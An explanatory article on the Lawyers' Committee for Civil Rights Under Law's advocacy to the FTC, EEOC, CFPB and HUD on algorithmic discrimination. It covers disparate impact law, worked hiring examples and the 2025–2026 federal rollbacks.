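# The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's filings on algorithms with the FTC, EEOC, CFPB and HUD

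## The organisation, the four agencies and the law on discriminatory effects

The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law is an American civil rights organisation that works mainly through lawsuits and legal advocacy. Leaders of the American bar founded it in 1963 at the request of President John F. Kennedy, who wanted "to mobilize the nation's leading lawyers" for the civil rights movement (*LCCRUL Info Sheet*, 2025). Since 2021 it has written, alone or with others, to four federal agencies about software that helps decide who gets a job, a home or a loan, or who sees an advertisement. The agencies are the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) and the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD).

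These filings sought new protections from 2021 to 2023, then opposed the removal of existing ones from December 2025 to July 2026. Much of the later dispute concerns disparate impact, the legal principle that a neutral rule can be discriminatory if it has unjustified unequal effects, even without proof that anyone meant to discriminate.

The organisation's work on algorithms belongs to its Digital Justice Initiative, which David Brody launched in 2019, according to the Lawyers' Committee. The current director, Leah Frazier, previously advised Lina Khan when Khan chaired the FTC (Tech Policy Press, *Leah Frazier*). The Lawyers' Committee describes the programme's methods as impact litigation, public education and policy advocacy. In 2020 it sued the men behind robocalls meant to scare Black voters away from postal voting, and the Federal Communications Commission, acting on a report from the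 Lawyers' Committee, proposed a $5 million fine. In one of the programme's current cases, *Equal Rights Center v. Meta*, the plaintiff alleges that Meta steers for-profit college ads towards Black users through ad delivery, the platform's automated choice of who within the permitted audience sees an ad.

### Letters, comments, petitions and lawsuits

Sending a letter takes an outside group less effort than any other way of approaching an agency, but a letter is also the easiest for the agency to ignore because the law requires no reply. It can still influence the agency's agenda, particularly early in an administration, when officials are deciding what to work on.

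A comment, a written submission to an agency's public docket, carries more weight. The Administrative Procedure Act normally requires an agency to publish its proposal, take comments and consider them before it makes, changes or repeals a binding rule. The agency must then explain the final rule, and courts expect that explanation to answer the significant objections. Sometimes an agency asks for comments before any rule text exists, through an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, as the FTC did in 2022 for commercial data practices.

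Much of a comment's value comes from how it may be used in a later court case. In February 2026 the Poverty & Race Research Action Council (PRRAC), the Lawyers' Committee and its Washington affiliate wrote *HUD's Implementation of the Fair Housing Act's Disparate Impact Standard* (2026), a comment that reads in places like a draft legal brief. They cited Supreme Court rulings that require an agency to connect its choice rationally to the facts and to acknowledge that it is changing position. They also objected that HUD had allowed 30 days for comment when 60 is the usual minimum. If HUD ignores these points, a challenger can identify the omissions in court.

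Any interested person may also formally petition an agency to issue, amend or repeal a rule. The agency must decide within a reasonable time and briefly explain any refusal, which courts rarely overturn.

The remaining option is a lawsuit, in which a person or group with a concrete injury asks a federal court to set aside a rule that is arbitrary, contrary to statute or procedurally defective. If the challenger wins, the court usually sends the matter back to the agency, which may try again with better reasons. Other organisations have recently taken this route. Rouzer (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued the CFPB on 29 October 2026 over changes to its credit discrimination rules. The Legal Defense Fund and the National Consumer Law Center represent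 them.

### What each agency enforces

What a filing can plausibly ask for depends on the statute behind the agency.

| Agency | Statute | What it covers | Basis for a claim about unequal effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC | FTC Act, section 5 | Unfair or deceptive business practices | None in the text; the argument must go through the unfairness test |
| EEOC | Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 | Employment | *Griggs* (1971), then the statute itself from 1991 |
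| CFPB | Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Credit | Historically Regulation B, the rules under the Act |
| CFPB | Fair Credit Reporting Act | Accuracy and use of credit and background reports | None; its duties concern accuracy, access and notice |
| HUD | Fair Housing Act | Sale, rental, financing and advertising of housing | *Inclusive Communities* (2015) |

The FTC's unfairness test asks whether a practice causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. The test does not mention discrimination, so the FTC filings need the most legal argument. Title VII explicitly covers disparate impact, but Congress did not give the EEOC power to write binding substantive rules under it, so requests to the EEOC are mostly for guidance, studies and enforcement. The agencies' roles also overlap, because the FTC and the CFPB both enforce the two credit statutes.

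### From *Griggs* to *Inclusive Communities*

Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, such as race or sex. An employer commits it by rejecting applicants because they are Black, or by using a stand-in for race, such as neighbourhood, in order to exclude them.

Disparate impact entered American law through the Supreme Court's decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power ran a generating station in Draper, North Carolina, with 95 employees, 14 of them Black. Before 1965 it confined Black workers to the Labor Department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in any other department. It then ended this policy but extended a high school diploma requirement to anyone who wanted to transfer out of Labor. On 2 July 1965, the day Title VII took effect, it added two aptitude tests for new employees seeking jobs in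 the better departments. The pass marks were close to the national median for high school graduates, so the tests would have screened out about half of all graduates.

The lower courts found no discriminatory purpose behind these requirements, and the Court of Appeals held that they were therefore lawful. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that Title VII prohibits practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation" unless the employer can show that they relate to job performance. Duke Power could not show this. White employees hired before the diploma rule were doing the work and winning promotions without diplomas.

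The doctrine rests on statutes rather than the Constitution. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Supreme Court held that unequal effects alone do not violate the guarantee of equal protection. In *Wards Cove* (1989), it made Title VII cases harder to win by requiring workers to identify the particular practice that caused a disparity and leaving them with the burden of persuading the court on business justification. In the Civil Rights Act of 1991, Congress shifted that burden to the employer and wrote disparate impact into the text of Title VII.

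The Fair Housing Act has no such text. The Supreme Court did not settle whether it covered unequal effects until *Inclusive Communities*, a dispute over where Texas allocated tax credits for low-income housing. SCOTUSblog's *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. The Inclusive Communities Project* reports that the Court held, five to four, on 25 June 2015 that such claims are available. Justice Kennedy's majority relied partly on Congress having amended the Act in 1988 without overriding the appeals courts that already read it this way. According to the Federalist Society's summary, he also saw these claims as a way to address unconscious prejudice and disguised discrimination. A racial disparity alone is not enough, because plaintiffs must meet a "robust causality" requirement connecting it to the defendant's policy. Justice Thomas argued in dissent that *Griggs* had been wrongly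 decided.

The distinction between disparate treatment and discriminatory effects matters a great deal for software. A developer who deletes race from the data before training a hiring model has a good defence to a disparate treatment claim, and a nearly complete one unless somebody chose a proxy on purpose. But deleting race may do little to reduce discriminatory effects. Training gives weight to inputs that correlated with good outcomes in past records, and many ordinary inputs, such as postcode or gaps in employment, are distributed differently across racial groups in the United States. A combination of them can carry much of the information in the deleted column.

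The same thing can happen with advertisements. Upturn's *Addressing Technology's Role in Housing Discrimination*, a July 2021 memo that the Lawyers' Committee co-signed, notes that a platform's ad auctions can produce a racially skewed audience even when the advertiser targeted a whole region. This can happen without anyone involved having a discriminatory motive that a court could find.

### The burden-shifting test, worked through

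Courts decide these cases with a three-step burden-shifting test. They ask whether a practice has an unequal effect, whether it is justified, and whether there is a less discriminatory alternative. For example, suppose an employer buys a screening score and applies it to 100 white and 100 Black applicants, and 60 of the white applicants pass but only 30 of the Black applicants do.

**Unequal effect.** The applicants must show that a particular practice, here the score, causes a disparity. The usual first measure is the ratio of the pass rates:

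$$\frac{30/100}{60/100} = 0.5$$

Under the four-fifths rule of thumb, from guidelines that the EEOC and other agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. At a white pass rate of 60%, the Black pass rate would have to reach 48% to clear it. The ratio takes no account of sample size, so courts also ask whether chance could explain the gap. The pooled pass rate is 45%, which gives a standard error of about 7 percentage points:

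$$\sqrt{0.45 \times 0.55 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{100}+\tfrac{1}{100}\right)} \approx 0.070$$

The 30-point gap is therefore more than four standard errors, and courts have tended to be suspicious at two or three. With 10 applicants in each group and the same pass rates, the ratio would still be 0.5, but the gap would be only about 1.3 standard errors, which is very weak statistical evidence.

The employer can still justify the score. Under Title VII, it must demonstrate that the score is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". Suppose it scores its existing staff and finds that 80% of those who would have passed do the job well, against 50% of those who would have failed. That is decent evidence, and if the case stopped here, the employer would probably win despite the 0.5 ratio.

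**Less discriminatory alternative.** The burden returns to the applicants, who must identify another practice that serves the employer's purpose equally well with a smaller unequal effect. Their expert retrains the model without employment gaps and commuting distance. The new version also passes 90 people, 80% of whom would do the job well, but it passes 49 white and 41 Black applicants. The ratio rises to about 0.84. An employer that refuses to adopt the new model is liable.

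The sequence is similar for housing. The defendant must show that its policy is "necessary to achieve a valid interest", a phrase that the Congressional Research Service's *Disparate Impact Claims Under the Fair Housing Act* takes from *Inclusive Communities*. The plaintiff may then respond with an alternative that has less discriminatory effect and still meets the defendant's legitimate needs.

Algorithms differ most from a diploma rule in the search for a less discriminatory alternative. A developer can often retrain a model with different inputs and compare the results in an afternoon. A rejected applicant has neither the model nor the data, and may not know they were scored. Many of the filings' requests for testing and disclosure make sense as attempts to reduce this difference in access to information.

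### The July 2021 letter

On 13 July 2021 the Lawyers' Committee and 26 other organisations signed *Centering Civil Rights in Artificial Intelligence and Technology Policy* (2021), a letter to three officials at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The letter's contacts were at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and Upturn, a research and advocacy group. The Lawyers' Committee did not lead the effort.

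The signatories complained that the Biden administration had left in place its predecessor's guidance on AI, which stressed innovation over safeguards, and had appointed no civil rights representative to a new task force on AI research. They asked the office to help agencies find where technology was entrenching racial barriers and write policies, rules and guidance in response. They also asked it to give civil rights groups and affected communities seats on formal bodies as well as a chance to comment, and they wanted federal research money to go to anti-discrimination measures.

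*Executive Branch Advocacy*, the Lawyers' Committee's list of its own work, describes the letter as asking the White House to direct agencies to use "all available legal authorities" against discriminatory data practices. This summarises the package fairly but is stronger than the letter's wording, which refers to supporting and helping agencies. The science office could not have ordered the FTC or the EEOC to act.

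The accompanying memos on hiring, housing and credit contained sharper demands. They went to the agencies themselves and relied heavily on powers the agencies already held. The Lawyers' Committee credited more than 20 groups with the letter and memos together in its press release, *Biden Administration Must Center Civil Rights Civil Liberties in Artificial Intelligence Policy*. According to a footnote in the letter, not every signatory had endorsed every recommendation. Only eight organisations, including the Lawyers' Committee, signed the hiring memo.

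### Executive Order 14281

On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025). It commits the government to eliminating disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" and requires all agencies to give low priority to enforcing it. The EEOC, HUD, the CFPB, the FTC and the Attorney General had 45 days to review pending matters that relied on such liability, and all agencies had 90 days to review existing consent judgments and injunctions.

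In the order, Trump made the constitutional argument that the law should guarantee equal opportunity rather than equal outcomes, and that the threat of liability all but forces businesses to consider race and aim for racial balance. He also made a practical argument that employers had given up useful job tests for fear of lawsuits, which hurt applicants as well as firms. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025) repeats both arguments more briefly.

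In the order, Trump described the doctrine as creating "a near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever outcomes differ, which is hard to reconcile with the case law. In the example above, the ratio of 0.5 was only the first step in the case, and the employer would have won on its validation evidence if no equally good model had existed. *Trump's Executive Order*, a reply from the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a civil rights coalition, accuses the president of "fundamentally misunderstanding the law".

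The argument about incentives is much stronger, and the government's lawyers have since developed it. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion that the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel wrote for the EEOC's chair on 9 June, relies on *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). In that case, New Haven had discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates did better on it and the city feared a disparate impact suit. The Supreme Court held that this was itself disparate treatment. The Office of Legal Counsel went further, arguing that even a neutral measure is intentional discrimination if the motive is to alter the racial balance.

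That reasoning applies directly to the search for alternatives. The invented employer changes models because of a racial gap, and the number of white applicants who pass falls from 60 to 49. Defenders of the doctrine can reply that the *Ricci* majority said an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity. Comparing two models before using either seems closer to designing a test than to throwing out its results. It is uncertain whether the present Court would agree.

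The Office of Legal Counsel left disparate impact and its three steps in place but narrowed each step. An employer would need to show only that its practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose, and aptitude tests would be presumed job-related. Applicants would have to prove that the practice, not outside factors, caused the disparity. They would also need specific evidence of an available alternative that works equally well. The causation requirement could be the most damaging for claims about algorithms, because a model's racial gap comes from correlations between race and schooling, wealth or neighbourhood, and an employer can nearly always attribute the gap to those factors.

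Neither the order nor the opinion repeals a statute. Zheliabovskii (2026), in *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*, pointed out that workers can still bring disparate impact suits under Title VII, and *Inclusive Communities* still binds the lower courts on housing. Private parties cannot sue under section 5 of the FTC Act, however, so when the FTC renounced disparate impact cases in August 2026 (Law360, *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*), rejected applicants and borrowers could not bring such cases under the Act themselves.

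State law offers another route. In September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance saying that they would continue to enforce civil rights protections in housing, lending and employment (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). Trump's order had already instructed the Attorney General to determine whether federal law overrides state rules on disparate impact.

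## The FTC: discrimination as an unfair practice

In the summer of 2021, weeks after Lina Khan became chair of the FTC, the Lawyers' Committee led a coalition letter asking the agency to treat discriminatory uses of personal data as a consumer protection problem. The signatories told the five commissioners that commercial data practices were "inextricably intertwined with equal opportunity" (Access Now, 2021). They asked for a rulemaking on unfair and deceptive data practices, an Office of Civil Rights inside the Commission, and more money and staff for enforcement. David Brody gave the legal theory in a Lawyers' Committee press release, calling discrimination "the quintessential unfair and deceptive practice."

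The coalition may have sent the letter twice. Access Now's *Civil society to U.S. FTC* dates it 29 July, while the Lawyers' Committee gives 4 August in its list of advocacy work. The Consumer Federation of America, which signed the letter, posted an entry for each date, *FTC Must Protect Civil Rights and Privacy in Data-Driven Commerce* (2021) and *Groups Call on FTC to Protect Civil Rights and Privacy* (2021). The Lawyers' Committee counted 24 organisations in its press release and 25 in its list, so perhaps one group signed late.

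The Commission responded to the request for a rulemaking within about a year. In August 2022 it issued an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, *Trade Regulation Rule on Commercial Surveillance and Data Security* (2022). Most of the notice's background discussion concerns privacy, particularly the weakness of consent. People cannot see what companies do with their data, do not have time to read the privacy notices, and often cannot refuse the terms without giving up a service they need. The Commission concluded that "individual consumer consent may be irrelevant". Among the harms that one person can hardly avoid, it cited reports that Facebook's ad systems kept job ads from women and that advertisers had targeted credit card ads by age.

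Several of the notice's 95 questions dealt with algorithmic discrimination. The Commission asked how common it was, how to measure it, and what to do about proxies for race or sex. It asked whether to protect groups that civil rights law doesn't cover, such as homeless people, and whether to act in housing, employment and credit, where Congress had already legislated. It also asked whether its unfairness authority could support rules against discrimination, which the coalition had treated as settled.

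### The two rules requested in 2023

The Leadership Conference responded to the notice with a comment welcoming the rulemaking. Upturn's *Comments on the FTC's proposed rulemaking on commercial surveillance and data security* went further and asked for a rule applying the unfairness test to discrimination, arguing that civil rights laws had not kept pace with technology. On 7 June 2023, 41 organisations sent a joint letter, which Upturn (2023) published, to Khan, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, then the only commissioners. The contacts for the letter came from the Leadership Conference, Upturn and the Lawyers' Committee. The signatories quoted Slaughter and Bedoya on the need to look beyond the civil rights statutes and on how discrimination meets the unfairness test.

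The signatories wanted one rule declaring discrimination an unfair practice, whether or not a company used software. They wanted another requiring companies that use automated systems in sensitive areas to take "reasonable and appropriate measures" to detect and correct discrimination, and making failure to do so an unfair practice. They suggested regularly testing how a model performs for different demographic groups, comparing models to find less discriminatory alternatives, and checking whether the training data were biased or unrepresentative.

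This testing duty would probably have changed more than the general ban, because it would have required the company, rather than a rejected applicant, to look for a better model before anyone complained.

The signatories took the idea from data security, where the FTC has for years treated careless protection of customers' data as unfair. But in *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order because it required a company to run a reasonable security programme without specifying what the company had to do. A rule that listed the required tests would mostly avoid this objection, but one that only repeated the phrase "reasonable and appropriate" might not.

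The signatories argued that data minimisation, the privacy principle that companies should collect and keep only the data they need, is not enough to prevent discrimination. They said that even strong minimisation rules fail to cover, or expressly exempt, public records, criminal and eviction records, employee records and data stripped of names. Developers often use these records to train the systems that produce discriminatory results. A tenant screening company could comply with a strict privacy law and still score people on old eviction filings. Minimisation can also make it difficult for a company to test for racial gaps, because it may leave the company with no information about race.

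The coalition also asked the Commission to write the discrimination rules separately from the privacy and security rules. It argued that each rule would be simpler, because the definitions have little in common, and that FTC staff and outside groups would find the process more manageable. Separate rules would also let the privacy rule survive if a court struck down the discrimination rule, though the signatories did not mention this. But the special procedure Congress set for FTC trade rules in 1975 is slow. It requires an advance notice, a proposed rule, a finding that the practice is prevalent and an opportunity for a hearing, and two rulemakings would mean doing much of this twice.

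The Commission published no proposed rule from the 2022 notice before Khan left the chair in January 2025. In August 2026 it renounced disparate impact cases, which makes it unlikely to adopt the rules that the coalition wanted.

### Applying the unfairness test

Congress put the unfairness test into the FTC Act in 1994. The Act lets the Commission treat established public policy as evidence of unfairness, but not as the primary basis for a finding. The FTC therefore cannot win just by showing that discrimination offends national policy. It must also show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, that they cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

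The signatories cited *Passport Auto* as proof that the FTC can challenge discrimination as an unfair practice. In October 2022 the FTC sued Passport, a group of car dealerships around Washington, D.C., that arranged loans for customers and could add a markup to the lender's interest rate. The FTC alleged that Black and Latino buyers paid higher markups than white buyers, typically costing them a few hundred dollars, and paid extra fees more often. Passport settled for more than $3 million.

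The injury in this case is easy to establish, because the overcharges were in dollars and small losses to many people can add up to a substantial injury. Buyers could have avoided it by shopping around only in theory, because a buyer sees just their own rate and cannot know that a white customer with the same credit got a better one. A markup does have benefits, since it pays the dealer for arranging the loan and the dealer may pass some of that on in lower car prices. But a flat markup would pay for the same work, so the racial difference adds no benefit.

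With algorithms, the third element is harder to analyze. In the earlier example of the employer with the hiring score, being turned down for a job is a serious injury, if the FTC can persuade a court that job applicants are "consumers". Applicants can hardly avoid a score they do not know about. The employer's defence is that the score picks better workers. But the retrained model picked equally good workers with a smaller gap, so the original score's larger gap did not benefit the employer.

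If there were no equally good alternative, the employer would win a disparate impact case but might still lose under the unfairness test, because the FTC could weigh the applicants' losses against the value of slightly better hires. The unfairness test may therefore reach further than the civil rights statutes. It also has neither their lists of protected groups nor their exemptions, such as Title VII's exemption for employers with fewer than 15 employees.

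### Whether unfairness covers discrimination

This reach alarmed business groups, who won the main court case on it. In March 2022 the CFPB, which enforces a nearly identical unfairness test for financial companies, told its examiners to look for discrimination as an unfair practice. The US Chamber of Commerce and several banking associations sued, and in *Chamber of Commerce v. CFPB* (2023) a federal judge in Texas set the change aside.

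The judge relied on the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide matters of great economic and political importance. He thought policing a whole industry for discrimination was such a matter. He also found that the law that created the CFPB used "unfair" and "discrimination" as separate terms, which suggested that "unfair" did not include discrimination. The CFPB later abandoned its appeal, so no higher court decided the point.

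The ruling does not bind the FTC, and half of its reasoning applies poorly to the FTC Act. Congress wrote the Act long before the modern civil rights statutes, in deliberately general language, and the Act does not contrast unfairness with discrimination. The major questions argument applies much better. Congress spent decades negotiating separate statutes for employment, housing and credit, each with its own defences. A judge could easily doubt that Congress had already given the FTC power over discrimination in all three areas through the word "unfair".

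Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas, two scholars of law and machine learning, defended the broader reading in *Unfair Artificial Intelligence* (2023). They argued that the FTC's flexibility was an advantage because the agency could reach software vendors, whom most discrimination laws don't cover, and consumer products that work less well for some groups. They also recommended building on the Commission's data security cases, as the coalition did. They make a good case that the authority would be useful, but a weaker one that Congress granted it.

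*Passport Auto* leaves the question open because the case settled before any court ruled on the theory. The FTC's December 2023 case against Rite Aid also ended in a settlement. The pharmacy chain's facial recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, more often in stores in mainly Black and Asian neighbourhoods. The FTC called the failure to prevent these errors unfair, and Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using the technology, so the FTC in effect enforced against one company the testing duty it never wrote into a rule.

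### The 2026 policy statement on "suppression of accuracy"

By July 2026 the Commission was arguing that efforts to prevent discrimination could themselves break the FTC Act. In Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, President Trump told the FTC to explain when the Act's ban on deception overrides state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. The order allowed 90 days (Moriarty, 2026, *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*). The Commission took more than six months, releasing its proposed policy on 1 July by a 2-0 vote. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that a final policy would advance Trump's goal of American "global dominance" in AI (FTC, 2026).

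The theory starts from what AI companies tell their customers. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their decision. The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) argues that a company may deceive consumers if it steers a system away from the objectives they reasonably expect, even to comply with state law. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) gives one of the Commission's examples, a developer that secretly trains a model to distort factual answers in order to correct "historical injustices".

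The Commission allowed two exceptions. Ordinary errors from technical limits are not deceptive by themselves, and a company may pursue other objectives if it discloses them prominently enough to change what users expect. A disclosure buried in the terms of service may not be enough.

This theory is reasonable for some cases. Suppose an employer buys a score that supposedly predicts job performance, but the vendor has quietly altered it for another purpose. The employer has not received what it paid for and would probably have wanted to know about the change.

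The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) led a comment on 31 July asking the Commission to withdraw the proposal. Eight organisations co-signed, including the Leadership Conference, the Legal Defense Fund and the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC). Their first objection was that the Commission had no evidence. It cited no instance in which compliance with a civil rights or AI law had deceived anyone, no study of its own and no enforcement action. The only state AI law it named was Colorado's, which the legislature had largely repealed and replaced before it took effect.

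That is a serious criticism of the policy, but it does not defeat the legal theory, because the deception test covers what is *likely* to mislead and the FTC need not wait for a victim. Colorado is still a poor example. Its replacement law centres on disclosure and consumer rights and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026). The Commission replied in a footnote that the new version "poses many of the same concerns". Its main concern, according to Arnold & Porter, is that a developer could still be liable when a customer uses its product in a discriminatory way.

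The two sides also disagreed about whether people trust AI. The Commission relied partly on a statistic that more than 90% of users do no further fact-checking, which it took from a Forbes column about research by the AI company Anthropic. The Lawyers' Committee and its co-signers cited surveys by YouGov, Gallup and others that found widespread distrust. Both could be right, since people often rely on things they say they don't trust. Neither the statistic nor the surveys show how a reasonable customer would understand a particular advertisement.

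The commenters made this last point themselves, and it is their best argument. Under the FTC's own policy on deception, the Commission must examine a specific claim in context, and it had pointed to words such as "useful", "reliable" and "helpful". The commenters called it a "bizarre leap" to conclude that consumers take these words as a promise that the product will ignore the law. Consumers do not assume this about cars or mortgages. In a separate comment, ACLU (2026) noted that the Commission's proposal had accepted that reasonable consumers do not expect output that the First Amendment clearly fails to protect. Discrimination in hiring or housing is conduct, the ACLU argued, so consumers have no reason to expect that either.

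The commenters warned that companies could now face federal action for obeying a state statute. They thought the same could happen to companies that obey older civil rights laws prohibiting disparate impact, and complained that the Commission gave no standard for when an objective becomes "unexpected". They argued that cautious companies would probably do less to comply with civil rights law as a result.

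The Commission answered that a state law gives way only to the extent that it conflicts with the federal one. But its exception for disclosure makes such a conflict hard to find. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* notes that a company could comply with both laws by stating prominently that its system puts compliance with state law ahead of accuracy. The FTC could still argue that state laws obstruct the purpose of the federal Act by encouraging changes that are hard to disclose. This argument is looser, and courts had not ruled on it when the proposal came out.

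In 2023 the coalition wanted the FTC to read a general consumer protection statute broadly enough to cover discrimination. In 2026 it objected to another broad reading, in which the FTC used the same statute to limit laws against discrimination. The positions are consistent because the legal tests differ, but a court that was strict about the FTC's authority might well reject both readings.

No final version of the policy statement appears to have followed by early December 2026.

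### When correcting bias costs accuracy

The legal argument rests on a factual one. The Lawyers' Committee and its co-signers described bias as "itself a source of inaccurate AI outputs". NCLC's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* accuses the FTC of assuming that any attempt to correct bias makes a system less accurate. Whether a correction reduces accuracy depends on what is wrong with the model.

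An employer has 70 jobs and 200 applicants, 100 white and 100 Black. A model estimates each applicant's chance of earning a good rating from a supervisor. It gives 50 white and 20 Black applicants a 70% chance, another 30 Black applicants a 60% chance, and everyone else 60% or less. If the employer hires the top 70, it can expect 49 good ratings, and it will hire Black applicants at 0.4 times the rate of white applicants.

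Suppose the estimates are right and the employer hires 35 people from each group instead. It replaces 15 applicants who had a 70% chance with 15 who had a 60% chance, and expects

$$55 \times 0.7 + 15 \times 0.6 = 47.5$$

good ratings. The correction costs 1.5 good hires. Title VII does not allow separate cut-offs by race, so the employer would have to reach this mix through some neutral change to the model, but the cost would be the same. When an employer already makes the best use of the information it has, no other selection can do better on that measure. Here the FTC's premise is correct.

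Suppose the employer now gives the applicants a work-sample test, which shows that half of the 30 Black applicants at 60% have a 70% chance and the other half only 50%. There are now 85 people at 70%, 50 white and 35 Black. If the employer draws lots among them, it will hire about 41 white and 29 Black applicants. The ratio rises to 0.7, and the employer still expects 49 good ratings. The old model was bad at telling these applicants apart, as models often are when the training data contain few people from a group or record the wrong things about them. The ACLU gives the example of a LinkedIn algorithm that favoured men because they pursued jobs more aggressively, whether or not they were better qualified.

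Both calculations trust the supervisors. Suppose that they wrongly give poor ratings to one in four Black employees who do the job well. A Black applicant with a 60% chance of a good rating then has an 80% chance of being a good worker, since 0.6 / 0.75 = 0.8. For those at 70%, the true figure is about 93%. With the original scores, the two ways of hiring now compare like this:

| Hires | Expected good ratings | Expected good workers |
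|---|---|---|
| 50 white, 20 Black | 49 | 53.7 |
| 35 white, 35 Black | 47.5 | 55.2 |

The more equal selection is more accurate, but a developer who tested the model only against the recorded ratings would report a loss of accuracy. More data of the same kind would not help, because the error is in the ratings. The developer would need another measure of performance, such as output records or reviews by people who do not know the employee's race.

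The claim that bias is inaccuracy does not always hold. If worse schools have left fewer Black applicants with a skill the job requires, a model may measure that skill correctly and still produce a large racial gap. The objection to the result is then about fairness, and calling the result inaccurate obscures that objection.

Disparate impact law partly accounts for this. Because an alternative must serve the employer equally well, the applicants could demand the work-sample test but could not demand that the employer give up 1.5 good hires. The FTC's more plausible worry is that a vendor afraid of being sued would make that sacrifice anyway, without telling its customers.

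## The CFPB: credit algorithms and targeted advertising

On 13 July 2021, seven organisations sent the CFPB and eight other federal regulators a memo on credit, the ACLU's *Addressing Technology's Role in Financial Services Discrimination* (2021). The Lawyers' Committee co-signed the memo, whose contact person was at Upturn.

The signatories mainly wanted regulators to make lenders test their models for discrimination. They asked for assessments by an outside firm or independent staff, and for records of the data and code behind each model. They also wanted the agencies to run their own checks, including a search for less discriminatory alternatives, and to examine actual lending outcomes as well as training data. Bank supervisors already examined "model risk", the danger that a faulty model loses the bank money. The signatories wanted the term to cover discriminatory results for customers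 too.

Such tests need data on race, which lenders outside the mortgage market are generally not allowed to ask for. The CFPB had instead estimated race from surnames and addresses, and the signatories suggested that it improve the method.

The signatories were cautious about new kinds of data. They thought bank account records, shared with the customer's permission, might help people who have no credit score. But search histories, social media and colleges attended could act as proxies for race, and customers might be unable to correct errors in them. The signatories also wanted new guidance on advertising and the return of a rule requiring payday lenders to check whether borrowers can repay.

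The requests for testing were based on the assumption that lenders were liable for unjustified unequal effects. Regulation B had recognised this liability since 1977, under what it called the "effects test". The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2025), issued on 13 November 2025, proposed replacing the test with a statement that the Act does not provide for it. It also proposed narrowing the ban on discouragement (deterring people, on a prohibited basis, from applying for credit). For-profit lenders would no longer be allowed to use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for special purpose credit programmes, which direct loans to disadvantaged groups. In April 2026 the Bureau adopted all these changes as proposed, in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026).

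### Whether the Act contains an effects test

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids creditors to "discriminate against any applicant" on the basis of race, sex or another listed characteristic. The CFPB argued that this wording covers only intentional discrimination. It relied on *Inclusive Communities*, where the Supreme Court said that a discrimination law covers disparate impact if its wording concerns "the consequences of actions" as well as what the actor had in mind. The Fair Housing Act meets this condition by forbidding anyone to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race, but the credit statute has no similar phrase.

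The effects test came from the Federal Reserve, which wrote Regulation B before the CFPB existed and cited only congressional committee reports to justify the test. The CFPB argued that those reports could not make up for the words missing from the statute.

The Lawyers' Committee and the ACLU submitted a joint comment, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2025), to the CFPB on 15 December, the last day for comments. The two groups relied heavily on congressional reports. In one from 1976, a Senate committee wrote that courts and agencies could consider the effects of a lender's conduct, not only its motives, and named *Griggs* as a guide.

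The groups also described the practices that had led Congress to act. Some lenders required a telephone listing in the applicant's own name, though couples usually listed the husband's. Others discounted part-time income, or rejected women for lacking a credit history when lenders had kept the couple's history under the husband's name. None of these rules mentioned sex, and a woman could hardly have proved that any was meant to exclude her.

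The groups added that the Federal Reserve and the CFPB had recognised the effects test for decades. They also argued that the Supreme Court had considered purpose, history and agency practice in *Inclusive Communities*, and that its reasoning applies strongly to lending, where borrowers rarely see how lenders make decisions.

The CFPB has the better textual argument. The current Supreme Court gives committee reports little weight when it finds a statute clear, and *Inclusive Communities* treated the effects language as of "central importance". The Bureau can also answer the argument from judicial history. Nine appeals courts had accepted disparate impact in housing by the time of the 1988 amendment the Supreme Court relied on, while for credit the CFPB counted two that had assumed it applied and two that had accepted it with little analysis.

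The Lawyers' Committee and the ACLU have a stronger argument about what Congress meant. An industry commenter objected that the reports came two years after the original 1974 ban. But Congress reenacted the whole statute in 1976, as the Bureau noted in its background discussion, so the reports accompanied the text now in force.

Section 805(a) of the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans, is the most difficult precedent for the CFPB. It forbids lenders to "discriminate against any person" because of race and does not mention effects, yet the Supreme Court said in *Inclusive Communities* that the section allows disparate impact claims. The Lawyers' Committee and the ACLU did not make this argument, although the CFPB had raised it in the proposal and other commenters pressed it.

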